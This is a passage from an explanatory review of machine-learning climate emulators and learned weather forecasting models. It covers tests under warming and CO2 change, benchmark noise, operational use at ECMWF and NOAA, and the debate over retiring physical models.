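Rainfall came out surprisingly well. Global rainfall rose by a similar amount to AM4's, and the theory behind the regional pattern is simple. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the winds carry more moisture from dry regions to wet ones. To a first approximation,

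Δ(P − E) ≈ 0.07 · ΔT · (P − E)

where P is rainfall and E is evaporation. With 2 K of warming, a region where rain exceeds evaporation by 2 mm a day gains another 0.28 mm, and a region with the opposite balance loses 0.28 mm. ACE2 and NeuralGCM both reproduced this pattern. They also widened the dry zones of the subtropics, which the formula does not predict but physical models do.

The likely explanation is that today's weather already contains the relationship between temperature, moisture and rain. But Zhang also found errors that partly cancelled. Heavy tropical rain normally begins when a column of air holds about 50 mm of water, and this threshold should rise in a warmer climate. In ACE2 and cBottle it rose too little, which makes rain too frequent. In the wettest columns, rain intensified too little in all three models. The average came out about right, but the errors may not cancel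 as well at 4 K.

NeuralGCM matched the physical response best, probably because its dynamical core forces temperature and wind to change together. It was also the least stable of the three models. It failed when Zhang added 2 K to the sea temperatures used for ACE2, so its results come from a slightly different set of sea temperatures. The public version also drifted until it failed on three types of NVIDIA chip, so Zhang had to run it on Google's chips.

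Other researchers disagree about how well NeuralGCM handles warming. In *Hierarchical testing of a hybrid machine learning‐physics global atmosphere model* (2026), Chen, Leung and colleagues found that its global-average response to uniform warming resembles that of physical models. In *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep‐Learning‐Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization* (December 2025), Han, Zhang and colleagues describe the original version as a failure, with severe temperature drift at 4 K of warming and unrealistic changes in wind. These findings are compatible if the model works under modest warming near the ground but fails under stronger warming or higher up. Zhang found that even at 2 K, NeuralGCM cooled the stratosphere, the layer that starts 10 to 15 km up, far more than AM4 did.

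### Drift towards the training climate

Weather models allow a quicker test of the same problem, because a forecaster can start them from a warm atmosphere and check the first few days of the forecast. Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026), in *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, started four learned models from the cold atmosphere of 1955, the atmosphere of 2023, and a warm atmosphere for 2049 from a physical climate model. They then compared each model's drift after ten days with the known temperature differences between the three climates.

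In the 2049 forecasts, GraphCast, a weather emulator from Google DeepMind, drifted back towards the cooler climate of its training data, most strongly over northern land in summer. GenCast, a related model that produces a range of forecasts, became too warm over the southern oceans and had almost no skill by day ten. NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS were more stable.

GraphCast's drift may come from the same damping that keeps emulators stable. The damping pulls temperatures toward what was normal in the training years, so in a warmer world it removes some of the real warming along with the errors. Stronger damping makes a simulation more stable but worsens its response to warming. If nothing opposed it, damping with a 30-day timescale would shrink 1 °C of warming to 0.72 °C in ten days.

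The 2049 atmosphere came from a climate model with its own biases, so those biases, rather than the warmth, could have caused some of the drift.

### Changing the carbon dioxide

Warming the sea by hand leaves out the cause of the warming. For a test that includes it, Clark and colleagues connected ACE2 to a slab ocean, a single well-mixed layer of water whose temperature T follows

ρ · c · h · dT/dt = F + Q

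where ρ and c are the density and heat capacity of water, h is the depth of the layer, F is the energy entering from the air, and Q is the heat that currents bring in, which stays fixed. If the layer is 50 m deep and an extra 4 watts enter each square metre, it warms by about 0.6 K in the first year.

The team ran GFDL's SHiELD, a physical model, with carbon dioxide at one, two, three and four times its 1997 level. They trained ACE2-SOM on 40 years from each of the one-, two- and four-times climates and kept the three-times climate for testing.

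ACE2-SOM did very well on this test. It showed no drift, and its errors were lower than those of the coarse version of SHiELD, by 74 per cent for average surface temperature and 70 per cent for rainfall. It also reproduced the warming over land that the ERA5-trained ACE2 had missed in Zhang's test. The two networks have almost the same design, so the training data must account for most of the difference. However, the test used three times the baseline carbon dioxide, and the training data included runs with two and four times the baseline, so the emulator had seen both a cooler and a warmer climate than the one in the test.

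The next test raised carbon dioxide by 2 per cent a year for 70 years, quadrupling it. Surface temperature and rainfall in ACE2-SOM followed the physical model closely, but the stratosphere did not cool steadily as it should have. It cooled too slowly, then its temperature dropped suddenly in the simulated year 2049 and shifted again in 2072. Clark and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to match each level of carbon dioxide with a typical stratosphere, instead of learning how the stratosphere changes over six hours. The training data contained only three levels, which would explain why the simulation jumped between them.

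A sudden quadrupling exposed the problem more clearly. In reality, the atmosphere can only warm as fast as energy enters it:

d⟨m⟩/dt = N_top − N_surface

Here ⟨m⟩ is the energy the air holds, N_top is the net energy flowing down through the top of the atmosphere, and N_surface is the net energy passing from the air into the ground and sea. In SHiELD, the two sides of the equation roughly matched. In ACE2-SOM, the air heated and moistened rapidly towards its final state without a matching supply of energy. The ocean warmed at about the right rate, but only because several large errors in the energy reaching it offset one another.

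Clark and colleagues traced this to the training data. In another experiment, they held the atmosphere fixed, changed only the carbon dioxide, and examined the radiation the model calculated. Carbon dioxide should directly affect the heat radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere and that reaching the ground. ACE2-SOM changed both in the right direction. But it also changed the heat radiation rising from the ground, which depends on the ground's temperature, not on the gas above it. In the training data, high carbon dioxide always came with a warm surface, so the network could not separate their effects.

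An overnight quadrupling of carbon dioxide is unrealistic, but in some realistic scenarios carbon dioxide and temperature would also stop rising together. If countries removed large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, its level could fall while the ocean was still warm. An emulator trained only on data in which the two rise together could be inaccurate in that case. Training on the run with gradually rising carbon dioxide did not fix the problem, and Clark and colleagues expect a solution to need different training data, a different model design, or both.

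### A hybrid model trained on one year

Han and colleagues report the best result so far for a model that never trained on a warm climate. Their network replaces the cloud and convection formulas in CAM5, a conventional climate model. They trained it on output from SPCAM, a slower model that runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every column of air. The training data consisted of about 42 million samples from one simulated year of the present climate.

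The team then warmed the sea by 4 K. The hybrid ran for ten years with real continents and did not drift. The table compares the hybrid and ordinary CAM5 with SPCAM in the warm climate.

| Measure in the +4 K climate | Hybrid | CAM5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in average rainfall | 0.92 mm a day | 0.89 mm a day |
| Average error in surface temperature over land and ice | +0.54 K | −0.92 K |
| Heaviest tropical rain | Close to SPCAM | Too rare |

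The hybrid's errors in the warm climate also had much the same pattern as its errors in the present one, so they largely cancel in the calculated change. Its response was similar to those of SPCAM and CAM5. But its surface temperatures were wrong by up to about 5 K in some places, mostly near the poles. Its air was too dry overall, and its clouds outside the tropics held far too much liquid water.

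Earlier networks had done worse even on a simplified planet covered by water. Han and colleagues cite one that worked with seas 2 K warmer but made large errors when they were 4 K warmer. They credit part of their own network's success to its memory of the column's state at the two previous time steps, which it receives along with the current state. When they removed the earlier states, the simulation became unstable.

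The network also works on one column at a time, which probably helps it in a warmer climate. A subtropical column that is 4 K warmer may look much like an equatorial column today, so only the hottest columns are entirely new to the network. A full emulator processes the whole globe at once, and no map in its training data shows every ocean 4 K warmer.

Warming also changes some physical quantities less than others. The amount of water in the air rises by 7 per cent per degree, so 4 K of warming raises it by about 31 per cent, often beyond the training range. Relative humidity, which measures how close the air is to saturation, stays almost the same. Han and colleagues found that their hybrid kept it nearly constant, as the physical models did. Other researchers use relative humidity as an input to their networks, so that data from a warmer climate stay closer to the training data.

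The hybrid is about ten times faster than SPCAM but five times slower than CAM5. The extra computing time over CAM5 is worthwhile only if SPCAM's clouds are more realistic than those from CAM5's formulas. The test cannot show whether they are, because it uses SPCAM as the reference for accuracy.

### Using the seasons as a substitute

Simulations of future climates take a lot of computing, and simulations with uniformly warmer seas are unrealistic. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose a test that needs less computing. They train a model on one season, such as winter, and test it on another, which has different conditions but the same laws of physics.

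They first checked whether a network's performance across seasons predicts its performance under climate change. They trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall from ERA5, once on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, and once on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks that did better across seasons also tended to do better across the decades. In the fourth, climate change had too little effect to separate good networks from bad ones.

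They then applied the test to seven kinds of network that predict the effects of small-scale processes, including five top entries from a public competition. They trained 336 models, each on one season in one region, and tested each on the three other seasons, which gave 1,008 results. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they used a ratio:

relative error = (error of a model trained on season i, tested on season j) / (error of a model trained and tested on season j)

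A ratio of 1.5 means that training on the wrong season made the error 50 per cent larger. On average the ratio rose as the two seasons became less alike, across all regions and network types.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude from their seasonal test that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data, but their evidence does not support so broad a claim. A model trained only on winter has no summer data to learn from, whereas Han's network was trained on a full year and then handled 4 K of warming. The seasonal test also leaves out carbon dioxide, which caused the worst failures in ACE2-SOM, and it scores the networks outside a running climate model. The test is more useful for ranking designs than for deciding whether one is good enough.

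The same team used the test to look for better designs. For sunlight and heat radiation at the surface, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers generalised best across seasons but was the least accurate within the season it was fitted to. A set of small networks, some for clear sky and some for cloud, each given only the inputs relevant to its case, ranked between the formula and the standard networks on both measures.

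### Pattern scaling and the noise in a benchmark

Scenario emulators face a different test. They have to do better than a very simple method called pattern scaling, which assumes that each place warms in proportion to the globe:

dT(place) = b(place) × dT(global)

Researchers use existing climate simulations to estimate b, the local warming per degree of global warming, for each place. If b is 1.5 for some inland region, then 2 °C of global warming means 3 °C there. The method has no hidden layers and can be fitted in seconds. It assumes that the pattern stays the same however fast the world warms and whatever causes the warming. That assumption is less safe for aerosols than for carbon dioxide because aerosols stay near their sources. The method also gives only average conditions, not weather.

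Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), a team led from MIT, compared pattern scaling with deep learning in *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators*. On ClimateBench, a popular benchmark, pattern scaling beat ClimaX, a network with about 100 million parameters, on three of four variables, including temperature and rainfall. The temperature result was unsurprising because local temperature rises almost in proportion to global temperature. Rainfall is less regular, so a flexible network should have had an advantage there.

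The problem was natural variability. A climate model run twice with the same emissions gives different wet and dry decades by chance, and ClimateBench averaged only three runs for each scenario. If chance variation in a single run has a typical size σ, the average of N runs still contains noise of about σ/√N, and the measured error is roughly

measured error² ≈ true error² + σ²/N

Suppose σ is 0.5 mm of rain a day, and the true errors of two emulators are 0.10 and 0.15 mm a day. With three runs, their measured errors are 0.31 and 0.33 mm a day, almost the same. With 50 runs, they are 0.12 and 0.17 mm a day, and the better emulator is clear.

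Noise also affects training, because a large network can fit the chance wet and dry decades in its training data as though emissions had caused them. Pattern scaling has too few parameters to do this. When Lütjens and colleagues switched to averages of 50 runs, pattern scaling was still better for temperature, but a deep network was better for local rainfall.

In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested how well scenario emulators perform when trained only on the past. They trained ClimaX and two smaller networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM, on simulations of 1850–2014, then tested all three on 2015–2023 and on two scenarios to 2100, one with strong emission cuts and one with very high emissions.

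In the high-emission scenario, ClimaX's temperature error rose by 6 to 8 per cent, depending on which climate model it was imitating, and its rainfall error rose by 7 to 8 per cent. The two smaller networks' rainfall errors rose by 4 to 7 per cent, while their temperature errors fell slightly. Navarro and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, because ClimaX was the most accurate throughout but its accuracy changed the most.

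These percentages are weak evidence, though. All three networks had errors of about 0.8 to 1.1 on the benchmark's scale, even for the period they had trained on, while the best emulators score 0.2 to 0.3. In one case, the high-emission scenario raised ClimaX's rainfall error from 0.79 to 0.86, so most of the error was already there. A network that hardly responded to emissions could also have a high and steady error, so a steady error doesn't show that a network is robust. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge the poor accuracy as a main limitation. They also point out that ClimaX had seen simulations from the same climate models before the experiment began, which may have improved its scores.

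### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model can score well on average and still fail completely to predict the rare events that matter most to engineers who design dams and flood barriers. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A grey swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

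Researchers trained several copies of FourCastNet, an NVIDIA weather emulator, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One copy received all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step scale. For the rest, they removed those storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They then tested every copy on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

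All the copies were about equally accurate for everyday global weather. But the copy trained without any strong cyclones could not extrapolate from weak storms to forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The copies trained without strong storms in only one region had some skill at forecasting them in that region, so what they had learned from strong storms elsewhere carried over.

The experiment covers one emulator and one kind of extreme, but it suggests that an emulator may be able to predict a storm that is new to a region if its training data include comparable storms from elsewhere, including simulated ones. Results from ACE2-SOM are consistent with this. Its training data included a climate with four times the carbon dioxide and therefore much heavier rain. In a climate with three times the carbon dioxide, it matched the physical model's rainfall extremes fairly well on a 4° grid.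 On its own 1° grid, it still produced too few of the most intense events, those in the top millionth.

### Checking a projection before the future arrives

A more general objection to trusting any of these models is that a projection remains unverified however well the model reproduces the past. Nobody can yet check a projection for 2080 against observations, and good results for the present support it only if the same relationships hold in both climates. In a learned model, those relationships are spread over millions of parameters, so an expert cannot simply read them and judge whether they will hold.

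Physics can already rule out many wrong answers about a future climate. Scientists found that cBottle's energy budget was wrong, and that ACE2-SOM created energy after a sudden change in carbon dioxide, without waiting until 2080. Such checks work better for rejecting a model than for accepting one. ACE2 conserves dry air and moisture exactly, but it still cooled parts of the land when the sea warmed.

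Researchers can test a model against real observations by training it on the 1980s and having it predict the 2020s, as in the tests by Stanley-Clamp and colleagues. The world warmed by less than 1 °C in that time, so the test covers only a small change in climate. Ice age climates differed far more from today's, but no hourly global record of them exists.

Some researchers use present observations indirectly. Across many physical models, the size of the seasonal temperature cycle is related to the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, so measurements of today's seasons can narrow the estimate of future warming. Scientists call such a relationship an emergent constraint.

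Held-out simulations can cover much larger changes, as with the climate that Clark and colleagues withheld from ACE2-SOM's training. They show whether an emulator agrees with a physical model about a future the emulator was not trained on, but not whether the physical model is right about that future.

Finally, scientists can run many models through the same experiment, as they have done with physical models for decades. Learned models now have their own version, the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Ai2, which leads it, wrote that these models' ability to respond correctly to different climate scenarios was "still largely unknown". Under the rules in *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), models train on ERA5 for 1979–2014 and then simulate the atmosphere up to 2024, given only sea temperature, sea ice and sunlight. Each model runs five times. Six groups submitted eight models and could also submit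 runs with warmer seas.

The models receive no carbon dioxide input, a choice that *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) attributes to concerns about overfitting. Carbon dioxide rose almost every year of the training period, so a network could use it mainly to identify the year. Without this input, however, AIMIP cannot test the direct effects of the gas, such as cooling in the stratosphere, so it would not have revealed the main faults of ACE2-SOM.

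The first results resemble those of the other tests. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), several models reproduced the main features of the historical atmosphere and its response to El Niño, but some underestimated the warming trend, and the models diverged when the sea became uniformly warmer. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* reports stable runs, an accurate average climate and realistic extremes under the same rules, but only for the historical period.

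When models disagree, at least some of them are wrong, but agreement is less informative because they were all trained on ERA5 and may share its errors.

Physical models are also an imperfect standard. Bischof (2026) reviewed several generations of coupled climate models and found that many old biases remain even though the models have become more detailed. Physical models also differ in how their clouds respond to warming, which is one reason a learned model's departure from AM4 is not always an error. Modellers adjust uncertain formulas so that their models reproduce the present climate, which does not guarantee good results in a warmer one. Clark and colleagues had to use a new version of SHiELD's convection formula because the old one tended to make the model unstable when carbon dioxide rose.

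The equations for motion and energy in a physical model still hold at 4 K of warming. The model's errors at that temperature come mainly from its adjusted formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes, which a hybrid model replaces with parts learned from data. A full emulator has to learn the equations of motion as well. In Zhang's test, the two full emulators got the changes in high-altitude wind wrong, while NeuralGCM, which solves those equations, simulated stronger westerly winds with warming, as AM4 did.

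## Learned weather models in official forecasting

Weather services began using learned models in official forecasting while researchers were still debating how these models respond to a warmer climate, partly because the services can check every forecast within days. ECMWF and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) now run learned models several times a day, alongside their existing physical models.

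### What makes a model operational

An operational weather model has to deliver forecasts on schedule because people plan their work around them, whereas a research model can run late or skip a day without much harm. When ECMWF's learned weather model, AIFS, became operational, a director at the centre explained in the announcement (ECMWF, 2025) that "operational" meant open access and round-the-clock support. Weather services also monitor an operational model's inputs and output, verify its forecasts against observations, and run a new version in parallel with the old one before switching.

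ECMWF followed such a routine when it upgraded the ensemble version of AIFS on 12 May 2026. It first sent users test forecasts through a separate channel so they could check that their software handled the new files. It warned them that test data from before 14 April might not be representative, and published scores for January to March. The new version then replaced the old one between the midnight and 6 a.m. runs. On the same day, ECMWF stopped running four experimental models from outside developers, including GraphCast.

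NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* describes the test environment that candidate models go through in the United States. Scientists use it to run the models in near real time and score them with the same measures as NOAA's main physical models. Demonstrations began in May 2025, and the first global models became operational that December. Public pages comparing those models with observations followed on 17 June 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026).

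ECMWF supplies forecasts to the weather services of 35 countries, and those services decide whether to warn the public and answer for the decision.

### ECMWF's AIFS

AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, went into service on 25 February 2025. ECMWF reports that it outperforms the centre's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), by up to 20 per cent on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. It uses about a thousandth of the energy the IFS needs to make a forecast, partly because its grid is coarser, with cells 28 km wide instead of 9 km.

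The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025. It makes 51 forecasts per run, each with different random noise inside the network, and is more than ten times as fast as the physical system, according to ECMWF (2025). *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares the two ensembles over a full year. AIFS ENS was up to 25 per cent better for conditions above the surface. It was also better for temperature near the ground at every range up to 15 days, and for rainfall in the first half of that period. The physical ensemble was better for wind speed 10 m above the ground and for temperature about 16 km up.

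The result also depended on the reference data. In the first days of a forecast, AIFS ENS sometimes looked worse than the physical ensemble when the team compared both with the IFS's own analysis, its best estimate of the current atmosphere. This disadvantage disappeared when the team compared them with observations from weather stations and balloons. An analysis contains some of the physical model's errors, so it tends to make that model look more accurate than it is, which is one reason to verify forecasts against observations.

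In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. AIFS ENS and the physical ensemble both gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain. AIFS ENS fell further short, probably because its coarser grid flattens the mountains. Two weeks later, during a heatwave in France, AIFS ENS came closer to the observed temperatures than the physical ensemble.

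Lang and Magnusson also list faults that average scores can hide. AIFS ENS produces false traces of rain in deserts, usually less than 0.1 mm every six hours, which could add up to as much as 6 mm over the 60 six-hour periods in a 15-day forecast. The first version's ensemble was also too spread out for many variables. It starts from the same set of slightly altered initial states as the physical ensemble, and ECMWF chose the size of those alterations for a model with larger errors.

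### NOAA's three systems

NOAA built its learned models from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather emulator. As Tabas, Wang and colleagues describe in *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (2025), they fine-tuned the published network by continuing its training on about two years of NOAA's own analyses. This took about four weeks on up to 32 rented chips.

In tests on 2023 data, the learned model was more accurate than NOAA's physical Global Forecast System (GFS) at longer ranges. By day ten, its error in a standard measure of large-scale weather about 5.5 km up was roughly 10 per cent lower. For the first two days, however, many of its errors were larger. Tabas and colleagues suspect that training on sequences of three days or more improved the later forecasts but worsened the early ones.

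Three systems became operational in December 2025. The figures in the table come from *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). GEFS is NOAA's physical ensemble.

| System | Forecasts per run | Computing needed | Reported skill at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | 1 | 0.3% of GFS | Better than GFS overall; worse hurricane intensity |
| AIGEFS | 31 | 9% of GEFS | Comparable to GEFS |
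| HGEFS (hybrid) | 62, combining GEFS and AIGEFS | GEFS plus 9% | Better than both across major fields; worse hurricane intensity than GEFS |

The 9 per cent figure is the fairer guide to how much computing a learned model saves, because AIGEFS and GEFS use the same grid spacing. The GFS has grid cells about half as wide as those of AIGFS, which accounts for some of the larger saving in that comparison. Neither figure includes the computing used for training.

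NOAA's two assessments of AIGEFS differ. Wang and colleagues call its skill comparable to that of GEFS, while NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports an extra day of useful forecasts. It is safer to plan on comparable skill until several seasons of public scores are available.

AIGFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones in the North Atlantic and the north-western Pacific better than the GFS five to six days ahead. For example, the GFS incorrectly forecast that Typhoon Gaemi would move west after its landfall in China in July 2024, while AIGFS correctly forecast that it would move north. However, AIGFS predicted the strength of cyclones less well than the GFS.

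### Why squared error blurs the weather

Tabas and colleagues name the mean squared error used in training as the most likely cause of the poor intensity forecasts. The same kind of loss made ACE2's rainfall too smooth. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on the first of two neighbouring towns and none on the second, so the truth is (10, 0). Three forecasts score as follows, with lower numbers being better:

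| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| (0, 10): the right storm over the wrong town | (100 + 100)/2 = 100 |
| (0, 0): no storm | (100 + 0)/2 = 50 |
| (5, 5): drizzle over both towns | (25 + 25)/2 = 25 |

The first forecast would at least alert both towns to a heavy burst nearby, yet it gets the worst score. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a slightly misplaced storm counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A storm's position is less certain further ahead, so blurred forecasts have a larger scoring advantage at longer ranges.

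This helps to explain why forecasts of hurricane tracks improved while forecasts of intensity got worse. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre. Averaging over several possible positions of the storm lowers the peak wind, but the middle of the blurred storm can still be a good estimate of where the centre will be.

One remedy is to change the score while keeping a single forecast. NOAA did this in AIGFS version 1.1, which the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026. The new loss is calculated from the waves that make up each map instead of from separate grid points. Such a loss can score a wave's strength separately from its position. In the example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) have the same contrast between the towns, whereas (5, 5) has none, so the drizzle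 forecast is penalised for the missing contrast. NOAA's *Change Log* rates the new hurricane intensity forecasts as comparable to those of the GFS, although it lists the change under version 1.0.

Another remedy is to train the model to produce a range of forecasts. AIFS ENS was trained with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is also the main part of the loss for the climate emulator ACE2.5-ERA5.

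The score is the average miss minus half the average difference between two of the model's forecasts. In the first town, 10 mm fell. If the model always predicts 5, its forecasts miss by 5 and never differ, so it scores 5. If it predicts 10 half the time and 0 half the time, its forecasts also miss by 5 on average, but two of them differ by 5 on average, so the sharp but uncertain forecast now gets the better, lower score of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

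When the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is calculated separately for each place, it does not measure whether an ensemble captures how rainfall in one place relates to rainfall in another. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on exactly one of two towns. An ensemble with half its members putting 10 mm on both towns and half putting it on neither would score the same as one with half its members putting it on each town, although only the second describes the storm correctly. Scoring the average over both towns as well exposes the difference, because the true average is always 5 mm. Version 2 of AIFS ENS uses a multi-scale loss, which compares forecasts over areas of different sizes.

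Diffusion models such as Google's GenCast also avoid blurring, but they run the network many times for each forecast step, while a model trained with the CRPS runs it once. Lang and Magnusson report that ECMWF's CRPS model was also more accurate than diffusion models in their tests, and that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted CRPS training.

### What the physical models still supply

AIFS cannot start a forecast by itself. Every six hours it starts from the same analysis as the IFS, which ECMWF produces from a short physical forecast and around 60 million observations. Its training data also came from physical models. The first AIFS ENS was trained on 38 years of ERA5 and eight years of the IFS's operational analyses. The thousandfold energy saving therefore applies only to the forecast, after the physical system has prepared the starting state.

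Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that Daryl Kleist, deputy director of NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center, attributes much of the learned models' skill to their training on analyses. Those analyses, like ERA5, are produced partly by a physical model.

This dependence continues after training. Before the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF found that the first version of AIFS ENS performed worse when it started from the new IFS version's analyses. The centre therefore fine-tuned a new AIFS ENS on trial analyses from the new IFS and introduced both new versions on the same day. An improvement to the physical model can worsen the forecasts of a learned model that uses its output, unless somebody tests the two together. NOAA had a related problem when it started GraphCast, which had been trained on European analyses, from American ones.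 The forecasts began with an abrupt jump, which fine-tuning on two years of data did not remove.

### Forecasts made directly from observations

ECMWF is trying to remove learned weather models' dependence on reanalysis for training and on an analysis to start each forecast. Its AI-DOP model, short for direct observation prediction, uses neither and trains only on observations placed on a grid, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). A prototype has been running in real time, and ECMWF presented it on 3 November 2026.

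To make a forecast, AI-DOP reads the past 30 hours of observations in five six-hour blocks. It builds an internal description of the atmosphere from these, steps it forward in time and converts it into predicted observations. The inputs include satellite soundings of temperature and moisture, sea winds from radar satellites, and reports from weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. The system still uses only a limited part of the available observations. ECMWF runs two versions every day, one with cells about 100 km wide and the other with cells about 30 km wide.

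The main practical gain would be speed. Forecasts can be ready within minutes of the latest observations, and because new data are processed every ten minutes, they could in principle be updated hourly or even half-hourly. For a fast-growing storm, a forecast that starts from hour-old conditions is much more useful than one that starts from six-hour-old conditions.

A second advantage of AI-DOP would be its independence from the analysis. If an analysis misplaces a storm, the IFS and AIFS both start from that error, but AI-DOP would not. A faulty instrument could still affect all three, because AI-DOP and the physical system draw on the same store of incoming observations.

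Running in real time is harder than testing on past cases because observations can arrive late, contain errors or stop. Satellites also fail, and agencies replace them with instruments that behave differently. A physical analysis handles a gap by relying more on its short forecast. AI-DOP has to learn to forecast from whatever observations arrive, so ECMWF needs to show that its forecasts remain skilful when the observing network changes. Earlier experiments produced skilful forecasts several days ahead, but the prototype has only recently started running in real time, so it cannot yet replace the physical analysis.

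### WeatherNext 3 in the Met Office's sandbox

Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), published on 3 September, describes a model that takes in live satellite data and updates every hour. dpa-AFX (2026) reports that the model's finest resolution is 5 km and that Google claims it beat the leading American and European systems in tests of temperature, wind speed and humidity.

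A weather service would want to run its own tests because the reported improvement in rainfall forecasts depends on the record used to measure it. According to the announcement, as reposted by GeoGarage (2026), the CRPS improved by up to 60 per cent against a NASA satellite rainfall record, 30 per cent against a radar-based record and 10 per cent against rain gauges. The satellite record was also one of the model's two sources of rainfall training data. A model can learn the quirks of a record it is trained on, so a large gain against that record is weaker evidence than a small gain against gauges. Gauges have their own faults, since each measures rain at a single point, but the 10 per cent figure is probably the better guide for somebody judging flood risk in a particular town.

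Google put WeatherNext 3 straight into its search engine, maps and chatbot. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, is being more cautious. Under a multi-year agreement with Google, its scientists are assessing the model in experimental sandboxes, which keep trial output separate from public forecasts. The Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* says they want to know whether forecasters can use it in practice, for instance to spot early signs of intense rain or see more detail around hills and coasts. The post gives no test results.

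The Met Office still bases its forecasts and severe weather warnings on physical models. New techniques have to pass its existing validation before forecasters use them operationally. Forecasters then interpret the output and reconcile differences between models.

During Storm Hans, both ECMWF ensembles pointed to exceptional rain but underestimated the peak. A forecaster who knows that a 30 km grid tends to miss the heaviest mountain rain can use that judgement to warn of more than either ensemble predicts. The decision to warn also depends on facts that a weather model does not contain, such as whether a riverside campsite is full. The forecaster's judgement is a safeguard only if forecasters keep checking the learned model after months of good results, and researchers call the tendency to rely on it too readily "automation bias".

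The Met Office expects forecasters' work to change, as it did when computers arrived in the 1960s, and expects them to shift their attention to where they add the most value.

### Whether to retire the physical models

The case for replacing physics-based models with learned ones starts with accuracy and cost. Reviewers quoted in an ECMWF newsletter found that learned forecasts are more skilful for many variables and change less from one run to the next. A weather service that keeps both kinds of model saves no money. Adding AIGFS to the GFS raises the computing bill by 0.3 per cent, and NOAA would make a large saving only by switching the GFS off. It could spend that money on more observations or more forecasters. A country that has never had a supercomputer may be able to run its own global forecasts for the first time with an open learned model.

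However, most of these learned systems depend on physical models for their starting conditions and for the new analyses they need for retraining. Replacing the physical models will be realistic only if systems like AI-DOP prove reliable. ECMWF also calls its physical ensemble indispensable for high-resolution detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system.

Keeping both can improve the forecast itself. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size σ, and the correlation between those errors is ρ, the error of their average is

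σ · √((1 + ρ)/2)

If the errors of two equally accurate forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the average is about 5 per cent more accurate than either forecast alone, and there is no gain if the correlation is 1. Physical and learned models make different mistakes, which probably explains much of the hybrid ensemble's advantage over either ensemble alone. Some of the advantage comes from having 62 forecasts instead of 31. For a well-calibrated ensemble, doubling the number would improve the CRPS by about 1.6 per cent, so a larger improvement would be evidence that combining the two kinds of model helps.

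A physical model also serves as a fallback. Emulators that had never trained on the strongest tropical cyclones failed to forecast them, as described in the previous section. With a physical model running alongside, forecasters would at least see that something was wrong. A service that closed its physical model would struggle to bring it back, because the specialists would leave and the code would no longer be updated for new satellites and computers. As a compromise, a service could keep the physical system for analyses, run fewer or shorter physical forecasts, and continue to compare them with the learned ones. This would save some of the money and preserve both the expertise and the fallback.

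Dependence on private suppliers is a separate risk. Companies have produced some of the best models, and Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) called the Atlantic season a banner year for Google DeepMind. But a public weather service that relies on a company's model may be unable to inspect it or keep using an old version, and the company can change the price or withdraw the model.

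NOAA reduced this risk by taking a copy of GraphCast that it could modify and run itself. But Google DeepMind did not supply the training code, which was tied to the company's internal systems, so Tabas and colleagues had to write their own. NOAA has since moved development of its global models to Anemoi, the open-source software that ECMWF and European weather services build together. ECMWF and 17 national services are also sharing datasets and trained models, so smaller services can adapt a learned model instead of buying one or training one from scratch.

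## Machine learning in power-grid operation

Wind and sunshine now determine much of the supply of electricity, and temperature determines much of the demand, so grid operators depend heavily on weather forecasts. They also use machine-learning models for tasks after the forecast arrives, such as estimating how much charge is left in the grid's batteries. Almost all of the models used in control rooms are advisory.

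Two American grid operators have published accounts of what they have tried with machine learning. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the flow of power to more than 27 million customers from about 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its staff describe their experiments, including several failures, in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024).

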